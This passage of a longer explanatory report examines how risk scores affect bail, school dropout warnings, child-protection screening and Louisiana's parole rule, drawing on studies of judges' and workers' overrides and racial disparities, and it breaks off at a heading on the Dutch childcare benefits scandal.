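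The recommendation followed directly from the risk level, so it gave no new information to judges who already knew that level. But in about 131,000 cases between March 2011 and June 2013, the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants who did not have to post money rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. Part of the increase came from judges who had not asked for the risk level before the law required it. After adjusting for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common for defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

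Another test covered people accused of misdemeanours who had no risk factors. A judge could see without a score that they were low risk, but the rate of lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points for them too.

Albright's explanation is that judges worry about blame. If a released defendant commits a serious crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can shift blame to the legislature that wrote it. The same worry can push judges toward stricter decisions. After a man released on low bail in Milwaukee committed a lethal crime, the district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail did not match the risk assessment.

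Lenient recommendations may have helped white defendants more than Black defendants. According to slides on Albright's study, judges departed from these recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants at the same level of risk. According to the abstract of the paper's 2024 version, this widened the racial gap among people with identical scores, but the abstract of the 2025 version doesn't mention race.

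This does not necessarily contradict Stevenson. Albright measures whether a judge required money bail, while Stevenson measures whether the defendant stayed in jail, and some defendants can pay their bail. Geography may also matter. If judges in mostly white counties followed the new recommendation more closely, white defendants statewide would benefit more than Black defendants, even if every judge treated the two groups alike. Stevenson's adjustment for regional trends would remove some of that effect.

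### How often judges follow the advice

New York City's tool estimates how likely people are to return to court. The Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* covers 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended release on recognizance (on a promise to return) in 88% of cases. Judges followed that recommendation in 83% of misdemeanour cases, 51% of non-violent felony cases and 30% of violent felony cases.

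The tool's recommendations were almost identical across racial groups. In violent felony cases, it recommended release on recognizance for 78% of Black and Hispanic defendants and 77% of white defendants. Judges' responses to these recommendations differed much more by race.

| Violent felony cases in which the tool recommended release on recognizance | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
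| Judge released on recognizance | 26% | 32% | 43% |
| Judge set bail or ordered detention | 44% | 39% | 29% |

The impact ratio between Black and white defendants was about 1 for the tool's recommendations and 0.6 for the judges' decisions. An audit of the tool alone would have missed this disparity. The study links part of the difference to judges giving too much weight to previous convictions, missed court dates and unstable housing, which the tool had already counted.

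Judges may also worry about new violence, which the tool does not predict. That could explain why they follow it so rarely in violent felony cases, although Imai and colleagues cite New York as a state whose bail law considers only the risk of missing court. Release also varied by borough, and people charged with a non-violent felony whom the tool recommended for release were 1.8 times as likely to be released in the Bronx as in Manhattan or Staten Island.

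Torres, Vaughn and Williams (2025), in *Detention or Dissent*, observed 330 detention hearings in one New Jersey courtroom, where judges see the PSA. Judges often departed from its recommendations, and most defendants were either detained or released under the strictest monitoring, including some the tool rated as lower risk. New Jersey holds these hearings when prosecutors ask for detention, so the cases are more serious than average, and one courtroom may not represent the state. In Harris County, Texas, judges departed from release recommendations as much as 66% of the time, according to the law review article *Judging Risk*.

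### Whether overrides improve decisions

A judge who overrides a risk score may know something the score omits. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this with 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges' decisions led to detention for 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and to release for 54% of those it recommended detaining. Release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation switched from release to detention, so judges did respond to it.

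The study compares each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, the researchers asked how often the 80% with the lowest scores would have missed court or been arrested again. Some of those people had been detained, so their outcomes had to be estimated. This was possible because the judges saw similar groups of defendants, as in the New York bail study, and some released nearly everyone. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again, then extended the line to a release rate of 100%. This gave an estimate of 14.7% for all defendants. They repeated the exercise for defendants below each cutoff score.

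By this measure, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had released the same proportion of defendants. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random.

The comparison with random choice is the less secure of the two. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those got into trouble. If the rate would have been 14.7% with everyone released, then only about 9% of the detained people would have got into trouble, and the jail was holding people who were safer than those outside. Money bail could produce that result, since it detains poor people whether or not they are dangerous. But the 14.7% estimate has a margin of error of about two points. At 16.7%, about 21% of the detained would have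 got into trouble, and the judges would look better than chance. The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is more secure, because the share was still at least 87% when the estimate relied less on extending the line.

The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for similar-looking defendants. The better judges were more likely to order treatment or counselling and less likely to set money bail. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and defendants' finances, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely than other judges to be in the better group.

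Weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated events. They became more likely to detain low-risk people if a defendant in another case had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. This fits Albright's explanation about blame.

Angelova and colleagues compared white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to get into trouble. About a third of judges produced a smaller racial gap in release than the algorithm would have. The more accurate judges also tended to have smaller gaps, which suggests that courts can treat people more equally without giving up accuracy.

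These results need not conflict with those from Dane County, where the judge did better than the tool. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only how well the algorithm ranked people. The Dane County study tested the recommendations as the county had set them, which were harsher than the judge's decisions. A tool can rank people better than a judge and still give worse advice if its cut point is in the wrong place.

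### Ignored scores and uneven overrides

One common explanation for these small effects is that judges ignore the scores, and there is good evidence that many do, at least after a while. Kentucky's judges could override the recommendation by saying a few words, such as "flight risk", to a court officer by phone, and most of the early change wore off. This took two months in Texas. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of research on judges who resist these tools emphasises the influence of their organisations, which may explain why a new tool on its own changes so little.

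Judges responded to the tool in Dane County, in Kentucky and at the cutoff in the mid-Atlantic city, so they were not simply ignoring it. A small average effect can also hide larger changes that cancel out. In Dane County, commissioners became stricter with people who scored 5, but the overall share of signature bonds in the interim data was almost the same in both halves of the trial.

The other explanation, that judges override scores more often for some defendants than for others, better accounts for the racial gaps. If judges overrode the tool equally often for everyone, they would weaken its effect without creating a gap that was absent from its recommendations. In New York, judges' decisions differed by race even though the recommendations were nearly equal across racial groups.

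Much of the unevenness probably comes from counting the same facts twice. A previous conviction raises the score, and the judge then treats it as a further reason for caution. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research institute RAND, found the same habit elsewhere, with judges who depart from a recommendation often penalising criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more than the tool does. Double counting affects Black defendants more, even if the judge never considers race, because they are more likely to have long records, partly as a result of heavier policing. Training judges on what the score already includes would be a cheap way to test this explanation.

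In Dane County, a weak score and a harsh matrix are more plausible explanations than either of these, because the commissioners partly followed the tool and the outcomes still did not change.

### The case for following the scores

The studies so far show that giving judges a score usually changes little, but releasing more people on the basis of scores might still work. Anwar and colleagues compared judges who often follow release recommendations with judges who rarely do. Of the judges studied, 15% followed fewer than 40% of these recommendations and 22% followed more than 70%. The judges who often followed them released more than three times as many defendants, and the people assigned to them were no more likely to reoffend. Racial disparities in detention were also smaller among these judges.

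This study is the best evidence that courts could detain fewer people without more crime, but it did not randomly assign judges to follow the tool. Judges who follow it closely may differ in other ways, such as where they work, which helped predict how closely they followed it. Part of the racial result may also be arithmetic, because detention rates cannot differ much between groups when a judge detains very few people.

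In the mid-Atlantic data, judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, of whom about 13 missed court or were arrested again. By a rough calculation from the study's estimates, the city could have released the 90 defendants with the lowest scores and had slightly fewer than 13 such cases. Releasing all 100 would have led to between one and two more cases than the judges' decisions did, and kept 17 more people out of jail.

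Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, switched from another risk assessment tool to the PSA in 2014 and changed its bail policies at the same time. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that the county released more defendants, with no increase in missed court dates or new charges. The policy changes may explain more of this result than the PSA does, since the county was already using a risk score.

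Other places had very different results. According to an opinion article in The Hill, detention fell sharply in New Jersey after the state adopted a score as part of its reforms, but rose in Lucas County, Ohio. In Kentucky, releases rose only slightly, yet missed court dates and crime also increased, which is a reason not to promise that release is harmless.

The recommendation that comes with a score may matter more than the score's accuracy. Kentucky's law recommended lenient bail for 90% of defendants when judges were granting it to 32%. Legislators could have used the same scores to recommend lenient bail for far fewer people, and Albright's results suggest that judges would have partly followed that recommendation. Kentucky later went further with a programme that released some defendants automatically, without a judge's bail decision (Albright, 2025).

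## Trials and natural experiments in schools and child protection

Courts usually use risk scores to help decide whether to impose a burden on someone. Schools mostly use them to decide whom to help, so the pupils with the most to lose are often those the scores miss. Child protection involves both help and burden, because an investigation can rescue a child from violence or put a harmless family through weeks of questioning.

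### Wisconsin's dropout score

In 2012 the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction launched the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which estimated how likely each middle school pupil was to graduate from high school on time. The department's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* lists the main inputs as the previous school year's attendance, suspensions and expulsions, changes of school, and state reading and maths test results. The models also used data on the pupil's school and demographics. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2025), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, name race, gender and family income among more than 40 inputs.

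The score ran from 0 to 100, with higher scores indicating a better chance of graduating. The department set the cutoff at 78.5 and allowed for a margin of error of about three points for most pupils. The table shows the resulting labels, with graduation rates that Perdomo and colleagues calculated for about 215,000 eighth-graders.

| Label | Colour | Approximate score | Share of pupils | Graduated on time |
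|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Green | Above 81.5 | 83% | Nearly 97% |
| Moderate risk | Yellow | 75.5 to 81.5 | 6% | 83% |
| High risk | Red | Below 75.5 | 11% | Under 70% |

School counsellors mainly used the labels to sort pupils entering ninth grade. The state advised schools to look at the red group first but did not require them to.

### Warnings that are mostly wrong

The newsroom The Markup concluded that when the system predicted that a pupil would not graduate on time, it was wrong nearly three quarters of the time. The Markup also reported, in *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*, that these errors were more common for Black and Hispanic pupils and that the state had known since 2021 that the predictions were unfair. Perdomo and colleagues found that the system ranked pupils well by risk, with an AUC of 0.80.

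Both findings are correct. In a group of 1,000 pupils, about 110 had a red label. Roughly 34 of them did not graduate on time and the other 76 did, so about 70% of the red labels were wrong. But only about 25 of the 830 pupils with a green label did not graduate on time, so that outcome was around ten times as likely for pupils with a red label.

The cutoff for a red label was high enough to make many wrong warnings inevitable. Even with perfectly accurate scores, three quarters of the pupils who scored 75 would have graduated on time, and all of them would have had a red label. A cutoff that flags many pupils makes sense for offering tutoring, since little is lost by tutoring a pupil who would have graduated anyway.

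The label itself can do harm, though. Pupils told The Markup that they found it stigmatizing and discouraging. Middle schools in the city of Racine once used the scores to choose pupils for a "Violence Free Zone" programme, which included sending disruptive pupils to a separate classroom. Scores meant to help pupils were then used to punish them, which made a wrong warning much more harmful.

### Two racial errors at once

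The researchers also found an error in the opposite direction. The scores understated everyone's chance of graduating, but most of all for white pupils. Among pupils with an actual graduation rate of 80%, white pupils had scores of about 35 and non-white pupils about 60. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would therefore reach white pupils before non-white pupils who needed help just as much. The same kind of error put pupils with disabilities and pupils from low-income families at a disadvantage.

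An invented example shows how a group can get more false alarms and still be underserved. It uses graduation rates close to Wisconsin's.

| | White | Non-white |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Graduate on time | 940 | 800 |
| Red label | 40 | 250 |
| Red label, but graduate on time | 30 | 165 |
| Share of red labels that are wrong | 75% | 66% |
| Share of graduates who had a red label | 3% | 21% |

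A non-white pupil who will graduate is far more likely to be labeled red than a similar white pupil. But a red label is a more reliable sign of trouble for a non-white pupil, so if the school can help only some of the pupils labeled red, non-white pupils should get more of the places than their scores suggest. Models that predict college success make the same two errors.

Which error matters more depends on what the school does with the label. If the label brings tutoring, the larger problem is that non-white pupils come too late in the queue, but if it mainly lowers teachers' expectations, the false alarms are worse. Using race as an input prevented neither error, so adding race to a model may not make its scores mean the same for everyone.

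### Comparing pupils on either side of the line

To test whether the labels led to help that worked, Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity, a method that treats a cutoff as if it were a small experiment:

1. They took pupils whose score, with the margin of error added, was within one point of 78.5.
2. Those just below the line had a red label and those just above it had a yellow one. Otherwise the two groups were nearly the same, because a tiny difference in the score had separated them.
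3. Graduation rates rise with the score anyway, so the researchers fitted a straight line to the rates on each side of the cutoff.
4. They extended both lines to exactly 78.5 and measured the gap between them, which is the estimated effect of getting a red label instead of a yellow one.

Pupils just below the cutoff for a red label graduated 4.8 percentage points more often than the trend above it would predict. This would be expected if red labels brought useful help, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to 11.6. The estimated effect of a yellow label instead of a green one was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1.

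The Markup's investigation, which drew on the study before it was published, reported that the system had no effect on graduation rates for pupils it labelled high risk. The data do not establish this, because the study had only 1,888 pupils near the red line, too few to distinguish a gain of 4.8 points from no effect. A gain of that size would be large, about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th.

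The method also provides little evidence about pupils far from the cutoff. A pupil with a score of 30 might have gained much more or much less from a counsellor's attention than one with a score of 75. If schools helped pupils labelled yellow nearly as much as those labelled red, the comparison would miss some of the system's benefit.

Many schools may never have acted on the labels. About two thirds of districts logged in to see the scores each year, but of the 80 districts that answered The Markup's survey, only 38% said they used them. Sara Croney, a district superintendent, recalled that the state "just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out.'"

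Randomised trials elsewhere have tested whole early warning programmes, including how schools act on the warnings. The largest, which Faria and colleagues reported in 2017, covered 73 high schools with roughly 38,000 pupils in three Midwestern states. About half the schools adopted a programme. After a year, chronic absence was slightly lower in those schools, but suspensions and the share of pupils with low grade averages had not changed, according to Perdomo and colleagues. Schools had found the programme hard to put into practice. A later trial in 41 schools over two years had similar results. Neither trial ran long enough to show whether ninth-graders who missed fewer days went on to graduate.

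### Predicting schools instead of pupils

Wisconsin may not have needed individual scores to find the pupils at risk. Perdomo and colleagues trained two models on the same records, one using everything known about each pupil and the other using only facts about the school and district, such as school size, spending and local income. They then compared the 11% of pupils each model rated most likely to fail, the same share that got a red label.

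| | Individual model | School and district model |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
| Attendance | 88% | 91% |
| Boys | 63% | 52.5% |

If a tutoring programme raised every pupil's chance of graduating by five percentage points, it would produce five extra graduates for every 100 pupils on either list. The individual model's greater accuracy would not increase that number.

This argument depends on the programme helping both groups equally. If it instead prevented a quarter of failures, it would produce about ten extra graduates per 100 pupils on the individual list and eight per 100 on the school list. The researchers suggest that pupils on the school list might benefit more, since they had better test scores and attendance. Nobody has tested which group benefits more.

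The school list also leaves out pupils who struggle in good schools. About 10% of all pupils were outside its high-risk group even though the individual model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. In 2020, a formula for UK exam grades caused an outcry by judging pupils on their school's record, but the harm here would be a missed place in a tutoring programme.

School data predict dropout so well in Wisconsin because the state is heavily segregated by income and race. Five of its more than 500 high schools account for 10% of the pupils who leave without a diploma. Over two thirds of the pupils in those five schools are Black or Hispanic, and more than 90% qualify for free or reduced-price lunches. The researchers warn against applying the result to places as different as New York City.

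In 2011 Wisconsin's education department asked for $20 million to send directly to struggling districts, under a programme called "Every Child a Graduate". Governor Scott Walker cut nearly $800 million from school funding, including that money. The department began piloting DEWS the following year, when the direct funding was no longer an option. Later research suggests that the department already had most of the information it needed to find the pupils at risk, but lacked the means to help them.

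That weakens the case for spending more on individual prediction, but it doesn't prove that grants would have raised graduation rates, since the study did not test them. An agency in the same position could first check whether individual scores find many pupils whom a list of schools would miss, and whether it has any help to offer those pupils.

School-level data would also avoid a legal problem, because a government that treats people differently by race must have a compelling reason and use race no more than necessary. According to García Mathewson's *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, argues that preventing dropouts is a compelling reason only if the system works. Cody Venzke of the ACLU recommends using aggregate data wherever it is sufficient.

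The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction told districts in a letter that it was pausing the system from 12 October 2023 while it explored tools that better met schools' needs. On-time graduation reached a record 92% in 2024–25, according to the department's *New, certified student data available on DPI's WISEdash Public Portal*. The record isn't evidence that the scores were useless, because most of those graduates started high school in 2021, when schools still had the scores.

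### Allegheny County's hotline score

The best-studied score in child protection is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, home to Pittsburgh, introduced it in August 2016. When someone calls the county's hotline about a child, a screener decides whether to send an investigator. The tool gives the screener a number from 1 to 20 that estimates the risk that a court will remove the child from home within two years. It draws on past reports and on court, jail and birth records, but leaves out race.

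The score applies only to reports that screeners may decide not to investigate, which mostly concern neglect. State law requires an investigation of every report that alleges abuse. If the score is 18 or higher and the report involves a child aged 16 or under, the default is to investigate, and a supervisor must approve any decision not to.

The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The county dropped that outcome because high scores could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect, according to the county human services agency's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). Removal is a closer measure of serious abuse or neglect, but officials decide which children to remove, so any bias in past removals can enter the score as label bias.

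*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compares screeners' decisions with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child with a high score and nobody else.

| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
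| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

By overriding the score, the screeners removed more than half of the racial gap that the tool alone would have created. The county never meant the tool to work alone, so the last row describes a policy that nobody had proposed. In New York, judges widened the racial gap when they departed from a pretrial tool whose recommendations were nearly equal across races.

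The comparison of accuracy is much less certain. The researchers first found that the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than screeners using it, but with corrected data from the county, it was 2 points less accurate. They concluded that the data could not show which was more accurate. Removal is a poor measure of accuracy in any case, because an investigation can itself lead to a removal, and screeners are not trying to predict removals.

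*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) did not find that screeners compounded earlier racial injustice in how they followed the tool, for example by accepting high scores more readily for Black families. The study also used a technical fault that had produced some wrong scores. Screeners were less likely to follow the tool in these cases, which suggests that they were using their own knowledge of the case.

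### Did the tool narrow the gap?

To find out what the tool changed, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares screeners who had it with screeners who did not, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool was introduced, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to order an investigation if a report involved a Black child. Afterwards, the gap was 3.3 points smaller.

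The gap fell most among families with the highest scores, by 6 points, or 65%. The tool made screeners more likely to investigate these families, probably in large part because of the default rule. Kentucky's bail recommendations had a similar effect on judges. The overall gap widened again in later years, but the gap among high-risk reports stayed narrower.

The racial gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, or about half. This estimate accounts for other changes in the county by using abuse reports, which the tool never affected, as a comparison. It is significant only at the 10% level.

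A smaller gap could harm children if screeners achieved it by ignoring Black children in danger. The study therefore counted reports that screeners had turned away but that led to a removal within six months. These fell from 3.0% to 2.7% of reports involving Black children and from 1.5% to 1.2% of those involving white children. Investigations that confirmed no allegation also became rarer for both groups. The decline in turned-away reports that led to removal was proportionally larger for white children, which fits the idea that screeners had been overlooking some high-risk white families.

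Stapleton and colleagues found almost no change in the gap. They counted children rather than reports and covered a shorter period, so the two estimates are not directly comparable. Two of the three researchers who wrote the more favourable study also helped to build the tool. Neither study found evidence that introducing the tool widened the racial gap.

### A randomised trial with hospital records

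A trial in a large Colorado county offers stronger evidence because it randomized workers' access to the score. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) followed 4,681 children reported between November 2020 and March 2022. Each weekday morning, teams of about five workers discussed the new reports and agreed which families to investigate. For a random half of households, they could look up a score from 1 to 20 that again predicted removal within two years. Households stayed in the same group if they were reported again.

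The score summarized a family's history with social services and left out the new allegation. Workers could ignore the score. They wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

Grimon and Mills judged the results by linking the children to statewide hospital data instead of relying on the agency's own records. They counted six kinds of visit that can be signs of abuse or neglect, such as injuries, exposure to drugs and avoidable emergencies. This reduces the label bias that comes from counting arrests or removals.

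| Hospital outcome | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury admissions per child | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Combined index of six outcomes | Average of 0 | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Children in the worst 1% on the index | 1.5% | −60% | 0.004 |

All six outcomes moved in the right direction, but none was statistically significant on its own at the 5% level. The researchers had preregistered the six outcomes, but not the method of combining them or the test of the worst 1%. The results are promising but need to be replicated.

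Workers investigated different families than before, including more children who later proved to be at risk of harm, but the number of investigations did not rise and high-scoring children were not investigated more often. Notes of the workers' discussions suggest that their choices changed because the score gave them the family's history in one number, so they could spend more of the meeting on what had changed at home, which the score did not cover. The gains were mostly in complicated cases.

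### Who gained in Colorado

Without the score, girls and Black, Hispanic and low-income children had more of the hospital visits that can signal harm. With the score, the gaps between these groups and other children shrank by 50% to 80%, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out no change. An earlier version of the paper reported the reduction as highly statistically significant because of an error in how the software ran the test.

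Black children also faced many more investigations than other children with the same score. Among children with below-median scores, workers without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children, while workers with the tool investigated both groups at about the same rate. The size of the change is very uncertain because only about 170 children in the trial were Black, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children.

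Simulations suggest that simply investigating the children with the highest scores would have done worse than the workers did with the tool. It would also have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income families, who have more past contact with social services. Corbett-Davies and Goel's argument for a single risk threshold does not fit this decision well, because the family at greatest risk is not always the one an investigation would help most. Workers had already investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children in the previous year, so another investigation might have added little.

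### Why the results differ from the courts

Judges in Dane County who saw a risk score made slightly different decisions, with no detectable change in crime or missed court dates. Colorado's child protection workers saw a similar score, and children seem to have been safer. One difference is that the workers' main job was to weigh a new allegation that the score left out, while much of what a judge looks at is already in the score, so judges may count it twice. The Colorado workers also had to agree on decisions in teams, and equity improved more in larger teams.

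Working with a score does not always produce such gains. In another large western county, software could display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) used this accident to study about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023. When the score was available, workers investigated fewer low-risk families and more often chose less intrusive investigations. Nothing changed for high-risk families, and the effects faded, as they did in Texas and Kentucky courts.

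The same paper cites mixed results from tools that agencies use after accepting a report. Some counties investigated more poor families, while others narrowed the gap. Poor families leave more records with public services, so a score built on those records can be higher because a family has had more contact with the state, even when the danger is no greater.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 4,752 reports in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw the score arranged more services and more foster care for the children at highest predicted risk, and people reported fewer concerns about children afterwards. There was no evidence that racial gaps widened. But the added foster care was also a very heavy burden, because it separated children from their parents. Some of the drop in reports may have come from the placements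 themselves, because a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that prompted the first report.

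## Cases where a score or formula decided the outcome

Child protection workers in Colorado could ignore risk scores, and judges often do. Some governments have instead made a score or formula binding, or acted on its output without examining the case unless the person affected managed to object. The six well-known examples below come from prisons, benefit offices and schools. Only the first three used a risk score.

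| System | What it calculated | What followed | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIGER, Louisiana | Risk of reoffending | No parole for anyone rated above low risk | Since August 2024 in this role |
| Childcare benefits model, Netherlands | Risk that a claim was wrong | An investigation, often with a demand for repayment | 2013 to 2020 |
| SyRI, Netherlands | Risk of fraud, from combined government records | A report to investigators | 2014 to 2020 |
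| MiDAS, Michigan | Mismatches between records of earnings | A finding of fraud, with a penalty | 2013 to 2015 |
| Robodebt, Australia | Average fortnightly income | A debt notice | 2015 to 2019 |
| A-level formula, England | Grades based on a school's past results | The pupil's final grade | August 2020 |

These systems are well known because they led to lawsuits or scandals, so we can't infer from them how common such failures are. Nobody keeps a list of binding scores that work well, or of harmful ones that reporters and lawyers haven't noticed. Amnesty International's survey of nine countries has the same limit, because its purpose was to collect cases of harm. The cases can still show how a calculation comes to decide what happens to someone, and how hard that decision is to undo.

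### Louisiana's parole rule

TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry) began as a way to decide which prisoners needed help. Louisiana's corrections department developed it with researchers at Louisiana State University. In 2017 the US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance funded a plan to provide services to 1,000 people at moderate to high risk of returning to prison. Keith Nordyke, one of the tool's creators, told ProPublica that prisons would flood the riskiest people with counselling, therapy and job training.

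The tool also helped some prisoners to be released. LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021) puts its accuracy at 80% or more, compared with 62% for the 13-question form it replaced. The old form rated most prisoners as medium risk, and according to Ed Shihadeh, TIGER's other creator, almost nobody was released as a result. TIGER rated most of them as low risk. LSU credits the tool with helping to cut the prison population by almost a quarter between 2017 and 2021, although 2017 laws had also made more people eligible for release.

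The parole board started using the scores in 2018 as one factor among several. Under the old law, set out in Justia's *2020 Louisiana Laws* (2020), two votes on a three-member panel were enough for parole if the prisoner met a list of conditions, including a low-risk rating. A prisoner without that rating could still be released if all three members agreed.

Louisiana Legislature's *Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024) ended that option. Since August 2024, prisoners have had to win a unanimous vote and meet every condition on the list, including the low-risk rating. Seven criminal justice experts told ProPublica that no other state uses risk scores to automatically rule out large parts of its prison population for parole.

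Alonzo Allen, who was serving 40 years for drug offences and for carrying a gun, went before the parole board in 2021 with a moderate risk score. The warden praised his work on his addictions, a board member asked whether the score might be wrong, and the panel voted unanimously to release him. Almost four years later he was working as a truck driver and had not violated his parole. Calvin Alexander had the same score and a similar record. He was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and he had taken the recommended classes and kept a clean disciplinary record. Two months before his hearing in September 2024, prison officials wrote to him that he was no longer eligible for parole.

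Alexander says officials told him that nothing he did could change his score. Most of the inputs ProPublica lists concern the past, such as age at first arrest, work history, marijuana convictions and earlier parole violations. Under the parole board's rules, published by Justia, the assessment uses "static and dynamic factors", so part of it may be able to change. Prisoners can see exactly how many points a course would take off their PATTERN score, but the Louisiana department did not answer questions about how it uses TIGER.

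When ProPublica and the local newsroom Verite News reported on the law in April 2025, about 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, had a moderate or high rating. Some of them would have been ineligible for parole anyway. Paroles fell from an average of 32 a month in 2023 to six a month after the law took effect.

### How much of the fall came from the score

The risk rule was only one of several changes. Governor Jeff Landry took office in January 2024, and the legislature passed three separate laws that spring:

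- Act 11 made the low-risk rating a condition of parole, and also raised the period without a major disciplinary offence from one year to three.
- House Bill 9 abolished parole for nearly everyone whose crime took place after 1 August 2024. Sanders (2024), in *An Act of Regression*, counts Louisiana as the 17th state since 1976 to end discretionary parole.
- House Bill 10 required prisoners to serve at least 85% of their sentence before good behaviour could shorten it.

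The TIGER rule therefore mostly affects people who were already in prison, because those who commit crimes now will generally not get a parole hearing. *Louisiana's tough-on-crime policies stand to cost public millions more* (Webster and Maldonado, 2026) cites a Crime and Justice Institute forecast that the state's prison population will double by 2034. The forecast concerns the loss of good-behaviour credits, not the TIGER score.

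In January 2026 ProPublica and Verite News published parole figures for Landry's first two years.

| | Two years before Landry | Landry's first two years |
|---|---|---|
| Parole hearings | 1,785 | 714 |
| Prisoners paroled | 858 | 185 |
| Share of hearings that led to parole | 48% | 26% |

At the board's old rate of granting parole, 714 hearings would have led to about 343 releases. Most of the fall in releases is therefore due to fewer hearings, and the rest to a stricter board. Landry had appointed five of its seven members.

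The score accounts for some of the missing hearings. The board cancelled at least 70 hearings between August and mid-December 2024 because of a prisoner's rating, or about 16 a month, while the total number of hearings fell by about 45 a month. That count leaves out people who never applied because they knew their rating. However, Francis Abbott, the board's executive director, says the 2017 laws had produced a surge of eligible prisoners, so hearings were bound to decline once those people had left. He adds that more of the remaining prisoners have committed violent or sexual offences.

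### The arguments over the law

Patrick McMath, the state senator who sponsored Act 11, argued that hopeless petitions were crowding out the prisoners who most deserved release. ProPublica replied that the number of cases the board heard had fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023, but this is limited evidence against his claim, because the queue can grow even when the board hears fewer cases. A better objection is that the score removes people like Allen, whose petition was not hopeless. Saving the board time this way is also expensive, because a year in state prison costs about $37,000, compared with $2,200 for a year of parole supervision.

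Landry argued on safety grounds that early release sent unreformed criminals back to their neighbourhoods. According to state figures, 22% of people released on parole returned to prison within five years, compared with 40% of those who served their full term. The gap partly reflects the board's choice of safer people, so it does not prove that parole prevents crime, but it suggests that the board could tell who was safer without a binding score.

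The constitutional objection concerns people sentenced before 2024. The US Constitution forbids laws that increase a punishment after the crime. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues that the chance of parole has traditionally been part of a sentence, and that tying it to a score prisoners cannot lower takes that chance away.

Courts have ruled differently on similar changes. Clarke's *Change in Texas Parole Law May Be Ex Post Facto Violation* reports that the federal appeals court that covers Louisiana held that Texas may have violated the ex post facto ban when it started requiring two thirds of the whole parole board to approve certain releases. The Supreme Court of New Jersey (2025) rejected a prisoner's challenge because the law at the time of his crimes already let the board consider the same information. Louisiana's old law also let the board consider the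 score, but it did not make any score a bar to parole, so the New Jersey reasoning would not settle the matter. No known court decision addresses Louisiana's rule.

Black people make up almost two thirds of Louisiana's prisoners, more than double their share of the state's population. Megan Stevenson, the economist who studied Kentucky's bail reform, argues that TIGER's use of work history and drug convictions penalises people from poor and heavily policed neighbourhoods. Her argument is plausible, but nobody outside the department can say how large the effect is without error rates by race like those in PATTERN's reviews.

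The low-risk requirement was still in place in 2026. Louisiana Legislature's *Act 425 (HB 280)* (2026) kept it while making minor changes to the parole conditions for juvenile offenders. Among other small changes, legislators voted to restore medical parole, and prisoners with conditional parole now have 24 months instead of nine to finish required programmes, according to Parole Project's *Advancing Reentry* (2026). Andrew Hundley, who runs the Parole Project and won his own parole in 2016 partly because of a low TIGER score, does not see these laws as a broader change in direction.

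### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

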